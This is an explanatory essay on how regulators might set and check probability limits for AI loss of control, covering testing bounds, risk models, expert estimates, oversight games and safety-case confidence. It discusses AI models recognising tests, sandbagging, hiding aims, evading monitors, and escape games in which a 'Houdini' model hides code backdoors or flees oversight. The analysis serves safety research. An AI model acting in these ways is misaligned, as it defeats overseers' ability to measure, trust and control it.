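"Near-certainty" is also a tolerance, expressed in words. A regulator that approved an AI system while 99.9% sure it would not cause extinction would be accepting a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, or up to 8 million expected deaths. Placing the burden of proof on the developer is still useful when there is little evidence. If the law only forbids risks above a certain figure, a developer that has made no estimate can say that nobody has shown its system exceeds the limit. Under the rule that Taleb and colleagues propose, the system would stay switched off until the developer made its case. A regulator could use both a numerical limit and this burden of proof.

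Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. States would have this duty even though scientists disagree about the probability. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what exactly the principle requires. Their argument also does not establish how much regulation is enough. A government that required only an annual safety report and one that banned the largest models could both claim to have met the duty, and a court would need some standard of acceptable risk to decide whether the first had done too little.

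The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle because, taken seriously, they forbid every option, including doing nothing. He proposed a narrower "catastrophic harm precautionary principle" for activities that might end in catastrophe when nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Under this principle, regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcome, compare it with the worst outcomes of the alternatives, and consider what it would cost to prevent. The case for precaution is strongest when the worst outcomes differ greatly and prevention costs little.

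Suppose a company wants to release a system that might escape human control, and a regulator is considering a two-year delay for testing. The worst outcome of release is extinction, while the worst outcome of delay might be two years without new medicines and the deaths those medicines would have prevented. That is a serious loss but a far smaller one, so Sunstein's principle favours the delay. It gives weaker support to a permanent ban, which would sacrifice much more and might leave people without protection against other catastrophes. The principle helps a regulator choose between particular options, but it doesn't give developers a level of risk to aim for in advance.

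### Which thresholds survive

Suppose a treaty limited the chance that AI causes human extinction this century to 1 in a million for all developers combined. Because the limit applies to the probability of extinction, it could be used without calculating an expected loss, and it would not matter whether that loss was infinite or failed to converge. Critics could argue that 1 in a million is too high because it neglects future generations, or that the governments that signed the treaty do not represent everyone at risk. Those objections would be reasons to change the figure or renegotiate with more countries, but they would not show that a threshold is meaningless.

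The arguments are stronger against other ways of setting a tolerance. A cost-benefit calculation cannot produce one unless somebody first caps the loss, and the result then depends on the cap. A tolerance for each model fails if the number of models is unlimited, and a company has no authority to choose a tolerance for the rest of the world. The treaty's figure would avoid these problems, but the governments could not derive it from a formula. They would have to choose it, guided by comparisons with other risks, and defend it as a political decision. To rule out even this kind of threshold, a critic would have to show that nobody can tell whether an AI system's risk is above or below it.

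## Estimating the probability without past cases

A limit of 1 in a million is useful only if someone can tell whether an AI system's risk is above or below it. With no past cases to count, researchers have tried to estimate the probability by running tests and counting failures, splitting the path to disaster into steps, asking experts for an overall figure, or setting AI systems against each other in games of escape and oversight.

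### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 1,000 times in a test environment and it never tries to escape. If the agent's chance of trying were p in each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be (1 − p)^1000. This is about 5% at p = 0.3% and smaller at any higher p, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. For n clean runs, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper bound on p, which is very close to 3/n when n is large.

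A bound of 1 in 100 million requires about 300 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the developer needs about 470 million runs in total.

Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined programs such as flight controls, whose required probability of failure can be as low as 10^-9. If that figure applies to each hour, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish such reliability. They also rejected two ways to reduce the testing. Extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs still required far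 too much testing. The second method was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version's mistake would not matter. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny figure, but the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot confirm that at such low rates either.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that engineers often cannot meet the strictest requirements, and more often cannot demonstrate that a system meets them. A program might meet a limit of 10^-9 failures an hour without anyone being able to show it. The same distinction applies to AI. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of 10^-9 an hour had prompted their work.

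Clean runs are also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to expect. If a tester starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next n will also be clean is only about one half. Other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works, can justify more confidence.

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so if each run takes an hour, 34,000 copies could finish 300 million runs in a year. But the resulting bound applies to each run, not to a year of use. A popular model might do a billion runs a year in real use, and a chance of 1 in 100 million per run would then mean an average of ten escape attempts a year. To show that the yearly chance of even one attempt was below 1 in 100 million, the developer would need about 3 × 10^17 clean runs. Most attempts would presumably fail, so a developer could meet a limit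 on permanent loss of control even if attempts were more common than that. But showing this would require an estimate of how often attempts succeed, which nobody can safely measure by letting attempts proceed.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same in every run, in testing and in real use. A model that can recognise a test may break the second assumption. Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then a thousand times lower than in use, and 300 million clean runs show only that the rate in use is below 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

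All copies of a model share any hidden aim that training gave it, so 300 million runs of one model are also not 300 million separate pieces of evidence about whether it has one. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a hidden aim at 1%. If a model with such an aim would reveal it in one test in a million, 300 million clean runs practically rule it out. If it would reveal it in one test in a billion, the same runs lower the 1% only to 0.74%. If it would never reveal it, the figure stays at 1% however many tests are run. The number of tests matters much less than the developer's assumption about how often a deceptive model makes mistakes, and the test record provides no evidence for that assumption.

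Researchers already treat models' ability to game tests as a practical problem. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list situational awareness and deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") among the abilities that help a model evade monitoring. They cite earlier studies in which models underperformed on evaluations to hide their abilities. More realistic tests would help. Monitoring the model in real use would also help, but it gives up the main advantage of testing, which is that a failure does no harm.

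### Splitting the path into steps

SaferAI models AI risk with a step-by-step method adapted from the one nuclear engineers use for rare accidents. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. They choose a few representative scenarios, split each into steps, and estimate what would happen without AI. They then estimate how much a given AI model changes each step.

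In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year on hospitals. To succeed, a group has to break in, spread through the network and lock the files, and its chances at these steps are 50%, 40% and 30%. That gives 100 attempts and six successes a year. At $2 million per success, the damage is $12 million. If a new AI model raises the three chances to 60%, 60% and 50%, there are 18 successes and the damage rises to $36 million. The model therefore adds $24 million in damage a year, which a regulator can compare with a limit.

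Most of the probabilities are experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues pair each step with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular problem were the hardest that its AI model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each step from the experts' ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

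A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates for two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. As a better check, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities that a human reviewer was to assess, and he objected to all three. He could do this because there is a long record of cyberattacks to compare the numbers with.

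Splitting a risk into steps may not make the total more accurate. One reader of the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked directly about the outcome of interest. Murray and colleagues partly agree. Finer steps are easier to estimate, but they force analysts to spell out particular paths and miss others that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Steps do, however, show where two experts disagree, whereas overall guesses of 1% and 10% contain no intermediate estimates to check.

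### How far the method reaches loss of control

SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues expected it to work for loss of control as well, because that risk also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. However, they noted that their step of estimating the risk without AI applies differently to loss of control, which has no such baseline.

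The next year, a SaferAI researcher co-wrote a much less hopeful assessment, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which says that for loss of control "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". Cybersecurity analysts can divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but there is no established list for loss of control. There have been no catastrophic cases from which to calculate a rate. Tests of a model's propensity, meaning what it is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do, are still too immature to supply the missing figures.

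Carlucci and colleagues are right about the current evidence, but two of the three gaps could narrow. Analysts could agree on a list of steps, and tests of propensity could improve. The third gap, the lack of past catastrophes, will remain. Precursor events can supply rates for the early steps, but estimates for the later steps will have to rest on judgement.

Even an agreed list might leave out a good deal, because harm can come from the way people and software work together when no single part has failed. To find such cases, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from systems safety, which study how controllers, feedback and delays interact, to a generic company that uses AI agents to write its own code. Working from published documents, they found, for instance, a stated delay of 30 minutes before monitoring catches up with an agent's actions. An agent that acts every ten seconds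 would take 180 actions in that time. They also found that the documents name someone with authority to widen an AI system's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. A related framework, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes the possibility that even an aligned AI system avoids its controls.

Methods like these produce a list of weaknesses to fix, but no probability. A developer can act on the list immediately, but a regulator cannot compare it with a limit of 1 in a million.

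Other specialists agree that the subject is at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own section. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, whose author worked on such models at the British government's AI Security Institute in 2024, calls the concept "quite slippery".

Two other limitations of SaferAI's method matter more for loss of control than for cybercrime. First, Murray and colleagues say that its ranges describe uncertainty about average outcomes, so it probably underestimates risks with rare but extreme outcomes, which they would model separately. Second, the method assumes that benchmark scores are accurate. If AI models hide their abilities, every scenario that uses those scores underestimates the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a fuller risk model, the estimated chance of AI models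 hiding their abilities would matter more than any other input.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models. All five combine estimated probabilities with guarantees that certain unacceptable events cannot happen under specified conditions. Developers can rarely offer such guarantees for current AI systems, because these systems are produced by training and engineers do not understand their parts well enough to reason from the design. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI that can be proven safe, since an estimate alone would be a weak basis for approving the most dangerous systems.

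### Where a figure of 12.8% comes from

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bowtie diagram, which places the accident in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences on the right. For each of six causes, the model multiplies the chance that the cause arises by the chances that the barriers against it fail, then adds up the results.

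| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance each barrier fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| Seeking power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceiving developers | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Aims that nobody can change | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| Disabling the off-switch | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

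The total is about 12.4%. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure because several of these inputs' ranges extend further above the input than below it.

Few of the inputs are engineering data. The 60% chance that a sandbox fails to contain a self-improving system rests mainly on accounts of a role-playing game, in which one person pretends to be a confined AI system and tries to talk another into letting it out. For many of the other barriers, according to the notes, the cited work gives no such number and the figure is an inference. The chances that the threats arise come partly from general forecasts of AI catastrophe, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and a survey of AI researchers whose median for extinction was 5%. The preprint cites its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, but this is weak evidence because the result is partly based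 on those estimates.

The narrow interval is also misleading because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so a high draw for one tends to cancel a low draw for another. When the analysts moved all six threats to the low or the high end of their ranges together, the total ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval. This wider range is more realistic because experts who are too pessimistic about one threat are likely to be too pessimistic about the others. It still leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure.

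The barriers are not independent either. Limits on computing power appear under three threats, and the simulation treats them as three separate barriers. A system clever enough to deceive its developers might also defeat the training and monitoring meant to stop it. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the total would be about 38%, three times as high.

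There is a more serious error in the preprint's reassuring conclusion that the expected severity after a loss of control is only 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. That figure has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing it by 12.8% gives a severity after a loss of control of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the model adds the scores of six consequences that can occur together.

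Even a more careful model of this type could not credibly show that a risk is tiny, such as below 1 in 100 million. If a threat has a 10% chance of arising and each barrier against it fails half the time, reaching that level would take 24 independent barriers. An analyst could list 24 barriers, but it would be implausible that all of them were independent. Such a model can still help to show that a risk is high, or which barrier to improve.

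### Scores and feedback

Huang and colleagues measure the factors that contribute to loss of control rather than estimating its probability. They score a model on its misaligned motives, such as protecting itself or seeking power, its ability to do harm, and its ability to evade monitoring. The scores come from 29 sets of tasks and cover 13 narrower qualities. The researchers multiply the three scores because a model that scores very low on one is unlikely to escape control, however high the others are.

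To check the combined score, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases each. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful objective and a weaker model reading the record afterwards did not notice. The correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 across individual models and scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in evading monitors. A threshold based only on capability would have missed this difference in failure rates.

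With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. The check is also easier to pass than it sounds, because each scenario was built from the same qualities that the score measures. Nobody knows how to convert the score into a probability per year, so a regulator could use it to rank models but not to judge whether a model's risk is within a tolerance. The simulations don't provide that probability either, since a model that passed all 400 cases would have shown a failure rate below 0.75% only in those simulations.

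The probabilities may also depend on one another over time. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race in which people rely on AI systems to help them build better monitors. As long as the monitors catch uncooperative behaviour, the AI systems' help is trustworthy and oversight keeps up. If monitoring falls behind, the help becomes less reliable, the next monitors are worse, and people permanently lose control. A fixed probability of monitor failure cannot represent this, because the probability at each stage depends on what happened at the previous stage. A small early difference could decide the outcome, which makes the overall risk harder to estimate even if researchers can measure how each part behaves.

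### What people say the probability is

When models produce such uncertain estimates, people often go back to asking experts for an overall probability, known as "p(doom)". In September 2026 these expert estimates reached a much wider public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

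Many people took this as a blunder, and others as marketing by a company about to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Marketing explains little about the estimates in general, though the suspicion is understandable, since saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI and no longer works for an AI company, has given an estimate of 10% to 20%.

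The figures also refer to different events. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while Hinton's, as Axios reports it, covers extinction with no date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. Anyone comparing these statements with a single risk threshold would first have to specify the event, the period and what they assume developers do in the meantime.

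Two people who assign a 10% probability to the same event can mean different things by it. One may think that every plausible future carries about a 10% risk. The other may think that alignment will probably turn out to be easy, but that there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is nearly impossible. New evidence could quickly change the second person's estimate, but not the first person's. Axios similarly observes that people inside a laboratory can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety alarm.

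The best-known case against using these probability estimates in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can count past accidents, but there is no suitable set of past events to compare with extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third way is personal judgement, which they think is not a good enough reason for a government to restrict what people may do, because reasonable people can reject it.

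Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions tells us little about their estimates of rare events, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Suppose a forecaster always says 1% for events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. On a common scoring scale from 0 to 1, this hundredfold exaggeration adds an average penalty of about 0.0001, too small to notice among questions about elections and interest rates. Groups of forecasters also disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with an excellent record put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

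The main reply is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as though the risk were low enough, and it has no better evidence for that than Hubinger has for 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor. He pointed out that people manage to use numbers for one-off events, such as a particular election, and that "unlikely" conveys less than "5%" without being any better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that elections resemble earlier elections. They still support government action, but prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

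Their criticism applies more clearly to some uses of these figures than to others. It would be a mistake to approve one system because experts put its risk at 0.9% and forbid another because they put it at 1.1%, but a strict threshold doesn't require that much precision. If we spread the record-holding forecasters' 0.38% evenly over the rest of the century, it is about 1 in 20,000 a year, almost 5,000 times Russell's looser limit. The estimate would have to be too high by that factor for the risk to meet his limit. It could be, since neither group has ever been scored on such an event. But then neither a developer nor a critic could rely on the estimate to show whether a system meets the limit.

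### How oversight games give a failure probability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to use measurements instead of opinions to estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, which they call the "Compton constant". They had weaker models oversee stronger ones and measured how the overseer's chance of success fell as the capability gap grew.

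In each game one model plays the Guard and another plays the Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. From the results they give every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 1 time in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compare each rating with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game. They can use the fitted lines to predict results for pairs of models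 that don't exist yet.

The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, one model, the Houdini, hides a flaw in a program and another, the Guard, inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who wins.

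In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted guard of the next, so a weak Guard need not face the strongest Houdini directly. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that the target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that the Guard is 400 points better at the game than an equally able Houdini. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, each is an even match, and the chance of winning both is 25%. Four steps give 33%, the highest for any number of steps. With eight, each step is more likely to succeed, but there are so many that the overall chance falls to 27%.

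Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps for each of their games when the target's general ability is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The success rates fall further for stronger targets. Even the figure for Debate is poor, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

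These are not estimates of the Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues do not claim that they are. They say their method would produce one if the games were more realistic. In the existing games, the Houdinis misbehave because a prompt tells them to, and pretending to escape is very different from escaping. The Wargames narrator also repeats itself, and put the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, into 12% of the stories. Stronger Houdinis did not win more often in Wargames. They did in Backdoor Code, but only because more of their flawed programs worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot. A Guard missing one flaw is also not a permanent loss of control, since somebody may find the flaw the next day.

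In these games, the effect of a growing ability gap on oversight depended on the task. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained nothing. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did. A developer could use these results to choose tasks in which the overseer keeps its advantage.

Even if the games were realistic, the method would have trouble showing that a strict tolerance is met. Engels and colleagues played 50 Wargames for each pair of models. If a Guard won all 50, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 6%. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, they would have to rely on the Elo formula at a Guard lead of 3,200 points. That is far larger than the lead in any match they could check, so the figure would come from the shape of the formula and not from the games.

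### Repeated trials

One attempt at oversight is rarely the end of the matter, because developers keep building new systems. Suppose that an occasion on which control could be lost comes up once in every period τ, and that the chance of losing it for good is p each time. Engels and colleagues give the chance of still having control after a time t as

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

If p is 1% and the occasions are monthly, ten years contain 120 of them, and 0.99^120 is about 0.30. People would have a 30% chance of keeping control for the whole decade, although each month looked 99% safe. Engels and colleagues also define a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half:

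t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

At 1% a month, the half-life is 69 months, or a little under six years. If the same 1% risk came up once a year, the half-life would be 69 years and the chance of keeping control for a decade would be 90%. Making the occasions rarer can therefore reduce the risk as much as making each one safer. Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance of extinction per decade, would mean a half-life of 66 years if it stayed constant.

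The formula assumes that each failure is permanent. If people recovered from nine failures out of ten, a 1% monthly failure rate would leave an 89% chance of keeping control for the decade. It also assumes that p stays the same. If developers learned enough to halve p every year, starting from 1% a month, the chance of keeping control for the decade would be 79%.

Uncertainty about p changes the result too. Suppose experts agree on 1% a month, but only because they think the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The chance of keeping control for ten years is then the average of 100% and 9%, or about 54%, instead of the 30% that a known rate of 1% would give. Applying the formula to the average rate therefore exaggerates the danger over a long period. A safe first year would also be mild evidence for the lower rate, whereas it would not change the estimate if the rate were known to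 be exactly 1%.

A regulator can use the formula in reverse to turn a limit for a decade into a limit for each occasion. A 99% chance of keeping control for ten years would require a monthly risk below about 1 in 12,000. Showing that by testing would take about 36,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would count only if the system could not tell it was being tested.

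## How much confidence a safety case must provide

An estimate of risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. A developer might calculate from its tests that the chance of losing control of a model is 1 in 100 million a year, but that estimate would be unreliable if the model had recognised the tests and behaved differently during them. Comparing the estimate with a limit is therefore of little use without also assessing how likely the reasoning is to be wrong.

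Operators in several dangerous industries write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

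A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, and evidence is the data that supports it, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with an invented example about an AI system that criminals might use for a new type of cyberattack. One claim is that the developer could notice such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument is that monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more, and they would switch the system off within another day. The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency procedure.

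The argument also assumes that staff begin each step as soon as the previous one ends and that the test resembles a real emergency. These assumptions are easy to leave out. In the example, there is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of the case, such as this one, a "defeater". The test result still stands, but it is now only weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency.

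A claim in a safety case may contain a probability, such as a yearly chance of losing control below 1 in a million. Confidence is the separate probability that the argument for the claim, including its assumptions, is sound. Barrett and colleagues compare it with the record of a weather forecaster who is wrong one time in 20 when predicting a sunny day. The forecaster can be 95% confident in the next such prediction, and that figure measures how reliable those forecasts are. The 95% confidence in the 3/n rule is narrower because it accounts only for chance in the test runs and assumes that the model behaves the same way in use. Confidence in a safety case has to cover that assumption too.

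A developer can make a weaker claim with more confidence. To compare it with a stronger claim made with less confidence, a regulator needs a way to combine the probabilities.

### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this, using the safety reports for particle colliders as their test case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so its total probability has two parts:

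P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A risk report can give only this figure, because no argument can fully include the chance that it is itself unsound.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Among 100 million such cases, there would be about one catastrophe in the 99.9 million with sound arguments and 1,000 in the 100,000 with flawed arguments. The total risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the developer's figure. Reducing the claimed risk to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

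The formula can also change how two systems compare. One developer might claim a risk of 1 in a million with 99% confidence, and another might claim 1 in 10,000 with 99.99% confidence. If the risk is 1% when a developer's argument is flawed, both systems have the same total risk, just over 1 in 10,000. A regulator that looked only at the claimed risks would think the first system was a hundred times safer.

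*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40 that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black hole disaster. But his reasoning could be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10^-24, which is 10^16 times his figure. Both assumptions are far too generous to his argument.

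When the claimed risk is as low as 1 in 100 million, doubt about the argument behind it raises the overall estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could also mean the true risk is lower than estimated.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that because there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The developer of a highly capable AI system could not use this reply, because researchers have described plausible ways for such a system to escape control, and there is no comparable way for it to escape if it is left switched off.

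They also apply the formula to their own argument. In their example, a report gives a risk of 1 in a billion, and they revise it to 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw for the formula, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of scientific papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal scrutinised its papers as closely as the leading ones do. Most retractions were for honest errors. Journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, so these rates are better read as a minimum, though physics may be less prone to error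 than medicine.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general account of how things work, and the model applies it to a particular case. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one type of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital staff, for example, get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

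Longer arguments have more places to fail. Dar and colleagues used about 30 steps to bound the danger from strangelets at 2 in a billion per year of running the collider. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, a much lower limit than Dar's. The formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

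Ord and colleagues call the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument the hardest of the three figures to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculated that if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, this figure had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for assuming that it was. This may be slightly unfair to the physicists, because a disaster also required several speculative ideas about black holes or strange matter to be true, whether or not the report was sound. AI developers can rely less on disaster being unlikely to begin with, since serious researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several percent or more.

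### The confidence that a limit requires

A regulator can use the formula to find how much confidence a limit requires. Even if the developer claims no risk when its argument is sound, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw must stay below the limit. The chance of a flaw must therefore be less than the limit divided by the risk given a flaw.

| Limit on total risk | Risk if flawed is 0.1% | Risk if flawed is 1% | Risk if flawed is 10% |
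|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

In the worked example, the developer would need 99.9999% confidence in its safety case to support the claimed risk of 1 in 100 million, which means the chance of a flaw could be at most 1 in a million. Even then, the possibility of a flaw would add another 1 in 100 million, bringing the total risk to 2 in 100 million. To keep the total at 1 in 100 million, the developer would have to claim a lower risk. If it claimed 1 in 200 million, for instance, the chance of a flaw could be at most 1 in 2 million.

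Forecasts of AI catastrophe give a rough idea of which column applies, if we assume that a developer with a flawed argument faces the risk that forecasters see in AI generally. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, which gives the middle column. The record-holding forecasters put the risk at about 1 in 20,000 a year, so Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million would allow a 1 in 5,000 chance of a flaw. That is 200 times the chance allowed under Hubinger's estimate, but it still requires 99.98% confidence in the argument, and the retraction rates suggest that we should not be that confident in a good scientific paper.

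A second argument can help a great deal if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a later collider study for using layered arguments. The study first gave reasons to think that tiny black holes would evaporate, then reasons to think that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge. Black holes from the collider would have to lose their charge to be dangerous when those produced by cosmic rays are not. Finally, the study used the survival of dense stars to show that even a stable, neutral black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

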